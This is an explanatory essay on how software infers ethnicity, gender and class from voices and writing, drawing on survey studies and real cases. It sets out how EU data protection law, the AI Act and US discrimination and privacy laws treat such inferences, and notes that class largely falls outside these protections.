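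*Personal information inference from voice recordings* (Kröger, Gellrich and colleagues, 2022) cites voice analysis products for job interviews and call centres as a sign that companies intend to infer sensitive attributes. It adds that the most advanced methods are probably trade secrets. Both points are plausible, but a product's existence does not show how accurate it is or how many firms use it to guess ethnicity or class.

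Call centres use voice analysis to check who is calling. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, collected voiceprints (numerical descriptions of a voice that can identify its owner) from about seven million callers. In 2019 the UK's data protection regulator found that HMRC had not given callers enough information or a proper chance to refuse, and HMRC had to delete about five million voiceprints. This system identified individuals rather than sorting them into groups, but the German office's software builds on similar technology.

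In 2025 the French call-centre company Teleperformance began using software that softens the accents of its Indian staff as they speak. The software works without inferring a worker's ethnicity, but it exists because customers react to accents.

Facebook used to infer "ethnic affinity" groups, such as African American, for its American users from content and behaviour, mainly what they clicked and liked. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude these groups from seeing a housing advertisement. Twitter's guesses about its users' gender are a similar case.

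Police used accents to narrow searches long before software could do it. In 1979, detectives hunting a serial killer in the north of England received a tape from a man who claimed to be him. The dialect expert Stanley Ellis correctly placed the speaker in a small area of Sunderland, but the man was a hoaxer. DNA evidence identified him in 2005. The detectives had wrongly assumed that he was the killer and treated the lack of a Sunderland accent as a reason to rule men out. They repeatedly interviewed the real killer, Peter Sutcliffe, who was from Yorkshire, and he murdered three more women after the tape arrived.

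### Why people cannot easily refuse

Someone can leave the income box on a form empty, but they cannot speak on the phone without an accent. Most people learned their pronunciation and grammar as children and use them without thinking, so a person who tries to sound different for a whole conversation will probably slip. Anonymising software can help with recordings and posts, but it is hard to use in an asylum interview. People also cannot control what others write to them, which can be just as revealing.

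The usual legal remedy is to tell people what will happen and ask for their agreement. A caller who agrees that a company may record a call "for training purposes" has probably thought about what they will say, but not about what the recording reveals about where they grew up. Asking separately about every possible inference would not solve the problem, because a company can later run new software on old recordings and make inferences that were not possible when the caller agreed.

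Some people also have no real choice. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) examines a different tool of the German asylum office, which copies data from applicants' phones. Applicants have to sign a consent form warning that the office will regularly discontinue their case if they refuse, so a signature is weak evidence that they agree. Germany's Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2023 that the office had acted unlawfully in the cases before the court because it had not considered less intrusive means. An applicant without papers who is asked to describe a picture over the telephone has a similarly limited choice.

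People can correct a guess about themselves only if they know about it. An asylum seeker receives notice of the test and can respond to the result at the hearing, but a job applicant whom software has marked as lower-class will usually see only a rejection. The guess may also spread further than the recording, since a company can store the word "Hispanic" in a customer's profile, sell the profile, and delete the audio that would show how weak the evidence was.

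People have always judged each other by their speech, and the landlords who turned John Baugh away did a good deal of harm that way, but software can make the harm worse. A landlord hears a few dozen callers and forgets most of them, while software can process millions of recordings, apply the same mistake to all of them and keep the results for years. It can also combine several weak guesses to work out who someone is.

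### What people know about these inferences

Kröger and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 683 people in Britain aged 18 to 69. They showed everyone a short video about what software can infer from a voice, then asked how aware of this they had been. Only 18.7% had been at least somewhat aware that a recording can reveal information about physical or mental health. 42.5% had never thought about inferences from speech, and another 28.4% had thought about them only rarely. People who had worked in computing or IT security also reported low awareness.

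These figures may overstate awareness, because people can easily feel they already knew something after watching a video about it. On the other hand, the 18.7% concerns health, and the researchers expected more awareness of age, gender and regional origin, which people hear in voices every day.

After watching the video, participants were only moderately worried, but they became less willing to use voice assistants. Written comments suggested that many unworried participants could not think how anyone might misuse the information. Kröger and colleagues conclude that regulators should not rely on informed consent, and that the law should treat inferences about people as personal data.

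The survey took place before chatbots became common, but *Beyond PII* tested 240 American adults in mid-2025. Each saw four short texts and judged which of eight attributes, including sex, income and education, a language model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. Nearly half were concerned once they learned what the model could infer.

The researchers then named the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the text so that a model could no longer infer it. The participants succeeded in 28% of cases. ChatGPT did better than they did, and a tool built to remove personal details did worse. Paraphrasing was the participants' most common strategy and the least successful. Replacing a detail with something more general or ambiguous worked better.

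The people in this study should have had an advantage, since about three-quarters had at least a four-year degree and 78% used a chatbot several times a week or more. However, they judged invented comments by fictional people, and might judge their own writing better. Neither study tested whether people know that their grammar or accent can reveal their ethnicity or class.

### European data protection law

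The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that this includes opinions and assessments, in a case about an examiner's comments on an exam script. If a company stores a guess about someone's ethnicity, gender or class under their name, the guess is therefore personal data, even if it is wrong. The person can ask to see it and to have it corrected. This already meets much of Kröger and colleagues' demand, but it helps only people who think to ask.

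Article 9 prohibits processing special categories of data unless an exception applies. These categories include data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exceptions include explicit consent and some public-interest tasks authorised by law. Gender and class are not on the list. Biometric data are on it only if someone processes them to identify a person uniquely, so that category does not cover a program that only labels accents.

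It may still fall under the heading of ethnic origin, because the Court reads "reveal" broadly. Three rulings matter here:

- In 2022, a case from Lithuania concerned officials' declarations of interests, which named their partners. The Court held that publishing a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation indirectly, and that this is enough for Article 9 to apply.
- In 2023, in a case against Meta, it held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information is correct, and whether or not the company intended to obtain it.
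- In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take them.

Software that reads a post in a dialect and outputs the author's ethnicity would very probably be covered, even when it guesses wrongly. It is unclear whether a company that stores voice messages and infers nothing from them would be covered too, because none of the three cases concerned speech. Almost any recording could reveal ethnic origin to someone, and if that were enough for the law to apply, nearly every voicemail would need explicit consent.

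Even the German software is a complicated case. A dialect points to a region, and in 2017 the Court ruled, under the EU's law against race discrimination, that a person's country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin. In any event, the German Asylum Act expressly allows the office to record speech to determine origin. Beck accepts this as a valid legal basis and objects mainly to the fairness of the processing.

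The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court ruled that a credit score counts as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The German government's insistence that the software does not bind caseworkers therefore matters legally. An applicant would have to show that the percentage in effect settled the case, which is difficult because a caseworker also holds a hearing.

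A European Commission draft leaked in November 2025 would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a characteristic, so it would no longer have covered most inferences. The Commission dropped this change from the proposal it published later that month.

### The EU's AI Act

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned certain kinds of biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their physical or behavioural characteristics. The ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

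The list omits gender, class and ethnic origin, although the GDPR names ethnic origin alongside race. The omissions are probably deliberate, because the Act's preamble gives sex, age, language and membership of a national minority as examples of biometric categories, but the ban does not include them. A shop could therefore sort callers into men and women by voice without breaching the ban. A program that labels an accent "Nigerian" is a borderline case, and a company would probably argue that it infers nationality or language, not race.

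The ban does not cover categorising biometric data for law enforcement or labelling lawfully acquired datasets, as researchers do when they sort recordings by accent to test speech software for bias.

Written text is almost certainly outside the ban. Biometric data come from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that text does not qualify, though one could argue that writing style is behaviour. In discussing a separate ban on inferring emotions at work and school, they treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric, but not the typed text. By the same logic, a firm may break the law if it infers race from a recording of "My brother be working nights", but does not breach this ban if it uses a transcript.

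The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but come with duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These include software that screens job applicants, whatever kind of data it uses, software that helps authorities examine asylum applications, and biometric categorisation by sensitive attributes that the ban does not cover. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Commission's original proposal for the delay left the wording of the ban on categorisation unchanged.

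Public authorities have until 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so the German software may not have to meet these duties for years. Asylum authorities also register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

### United States law

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. People there rely for protection on discrimination law, which applies once someone has been treated worse, and on state privacy laws.

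Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It does not list accent, but federal regulations define national origin discrimination to include discrimination based on a group's linguistic characteristics. Courts allow employers to reject someone for an accent if it materially interferes with the job. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), Manuel Fragante, who was from the Philippines, had scored highest of 721 people on a test for a clerk's job at a motor vehicle office. The city rejected him because of his accent, and he lost because the job involved constantly dealing with the public.

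African American English (AAE) fits this framework badly because its speakers have no foreign national origin to point to, so they have to argue that the employer discriminated by race. An employer can answer that it treats all AAE speakers alike, including white ones. The worker can then argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral rule harms one race more than others and the job does not require the rule.

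Regulators' rule of thumb for spotting disparate impact is that each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The invented company that rejected 30% of AAE writers and 20% of standard English writers would pass this initial check, because it accepts 74% of African Americans and 79.8% of other people, a ratio of 0.93. Comparing the two dialects directly gives 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875, which also passes. A worker could still win with statistical evidence from many applicants. Since an executive order of April 2025, however, federal agencies have given disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves them mostly to private plaintiffs and the states.

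The Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination by race and national origin in housing, and it covers a landlord who turns callers away because they sound Black. Proving such discrimination usually takes a second caller with a different voice, as in Baugh's experiment.

Some states go further. California's rules make accent discrimination at work unlawful unless the accent materially interferes with the job. Since October 2025, they have also included a warning that software analysing an applicant's tone of voice may discriminate. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The law does not list dialects as a proxy.

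State privacy laws are uneven. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and people can sue violators for damages. The law covers data that can identify a person, so it is unclear how far it applies to software that only labels an accent. In *Carpenter v. McDonald's*, a customer alleged that a drive-through ordering system analysed voices for age, gender, accent and nationality. A federal judge let the claim proceed in 2022 without deciding whether the system did this.

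California treats inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone as personal information. Its attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are entitled to see these inferences. Colorado's rules generally require consent for inferences that indicate racial or ethnic origin. Both states come closer than federal law to letting people find out what has been inferred about them, but neither gives special protection to inferences about class.

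### The gap on class

The table summarises how the main laws treat the three attributes.

| Law | Ethnicity | Gender | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, special categories | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI Act, ban on biometric categorisation | Race only | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU discrimination law on employment | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US discrimination law on employment and housing | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

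Some laws do address class. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which PRO ASYL cites against the German bill, prohibits discrimination by social origin, property and language as well as ethnic origin. But the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and governments applying EU law, so it does little for someone a private firm rejects for sounding working-class. The AI Act also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their social or economic situation in ways that cause significant harm. This could cover software that detects poverty from a person's voice in order to sell them ruinous loans, but probably not software that marks down job applicants for sounding working-class.

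France has gone further than most countries. Since 2016 it has prohibited discrimination against people because of an economic vulnerability that is apparent or known to the discriminator. In 2020 its National Assembly voted to add accent to the prohibited grounds, but the bill stalled in the Senate.

In most places, then, an employer who rejects everyone who says "walkin'" breaks no discrimination law unless the rule falls more heavily on a protected group, which it may well do. In Detroit in the 1960s, Black speakers used this pronunciation more than white speakers did, and a Black applicant could use such a difference to bring a race discrimination claim. A white working-class woman rejected for the same pronunciation would have no claim.
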